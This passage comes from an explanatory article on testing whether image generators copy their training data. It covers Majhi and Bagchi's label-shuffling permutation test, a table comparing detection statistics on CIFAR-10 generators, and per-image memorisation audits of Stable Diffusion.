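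C_T measures distances only to the training set. Stein and colleagues' modified version instead tests whether training images are closer to the outputs than test images are. The cluster centres are about equally close to both sets, so the modified score stays near 0 for them and falls sharply only for replay. With CLIP embeddings, the modified score also tracked the measured copying on CIFAR-10 well, but across encoders the relation was too weak for Stein and colleagues to recommend the score over a direct search.

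### Tests that shuffle training and held-out images

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, turn this symmetry into a formal test, published in October 2026:

1. Before training, split the real images at random into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Count the outputs that lie within a small radius of a training image, and subtract the number that lie within the same radius of a held-out image. The radius is a quarter of the median distance between neighbouring real images, so that only near-duplicates count.
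3. Pool the real images, relabel them at random as "training" or "held-out", and repeat the count. Majhi and Bagchi do this 199 times.
4. Compute a p-value from the relabellings, as in an ordinary permutation test.

The permutation tests described earlier shuffle real and generated images together. This test keeps the generated images fixed and shuffles only the training and held-out labels of the real images. A generator that produces mostly typical images is close to many images in both sets, so its outputs should not be systematically closer to the training images. In one example with artificial data, a generator that had never seen the training set but produced points too close to the centre got a Z_U of −9.8, which would normally indicate heavy copying. The label-shuffling test gave p = 0.91, so it found no evidence of copying.

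They tested several statistics on small generators trained on CIFAR-10 images. Four of the generators copied heavily, and 24 copied essentially nothing.

| Test | Copying generators detected, of 4 | Other generators flagged, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Z_U with its usual threshold | 4 | 10 |
| Z_U with shuffled labels | 4 | 5 |
| Share of outputs nearer to a training image, shuffled labels | 4 | 7 |
| Count of near-duplicates, shuffled labels | 4 | 0 |

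Shuffling the labels removes only some of the false positives, because a generator can depend on its training images without copying any of them. Only the count limited to near-duplicates is unaffected by that dependence.

The count is also more sensitive to rare copying. When Majhi and Bagchi replaced 10 of 500 outputs with slightly noisy copies, the count detected them in every trial, whereas Z_U and the share of nearer outputs needed about 50 copies. With five copies, the count detected them in most trials. Copies that arise naturally seem harder to detect. One generator made 24 copies among 500 outputs, and the statistic that Majhi and Bagchi recommend, which adds up similar counts over all smaller radii, gave p = 0.055, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The images were tiny and the samples small, so the test's sensitivity on high-resolution images remains unknown.

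The makers of Stable Diffusion did not hold out a random set of images, so Majhi and Bagchi tested one training image at a time. For each of 61 images that the model is known to have memorised, they generated pictures from prompts that trigger the memorised image and took the median SSCD similarity between the pictures and that image. They compared this with the medians for 300 ordinary training images, using pictures generated from each image's own caption. The audit confirmed 36 of the 61 images, with an expected share of false detections of at most 5%. Using the highest similarity instead of the median confirmed about 46, because some prompts produce a copy only occasionally.

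The choice of comparison images matters a great deal. Majhi and Bagchi also tried the more obvious test of whether generated images resemble their source image more than they resemble random images, but it wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 ordinary images. An image generated from the caption "a red bicycle against a white wall" will resemble the photograph that came with that caption, whether or not the model copied it.

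This kind of audit still needs a list of images that the model may have copied. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* similarly measures copying in Stable Diffusion by comparing each output with 500 known memorised images and keeping the highest SSCD similarity, so it misses copies of any other training image.

A list of candidate sources can also contain single images when the model copies templates, which are layouts that many training images share. Stable Diffusion 2 tends to copy templates. When Majhi and Bagchi audited 164 candidate source images for this model one by one, they confirmed none, although 1,184 of the 1,576 outputs copied at least one candidate. When they tested each prompt's outputs against all the candidates together, they flagged 189 of the 197 prompts.
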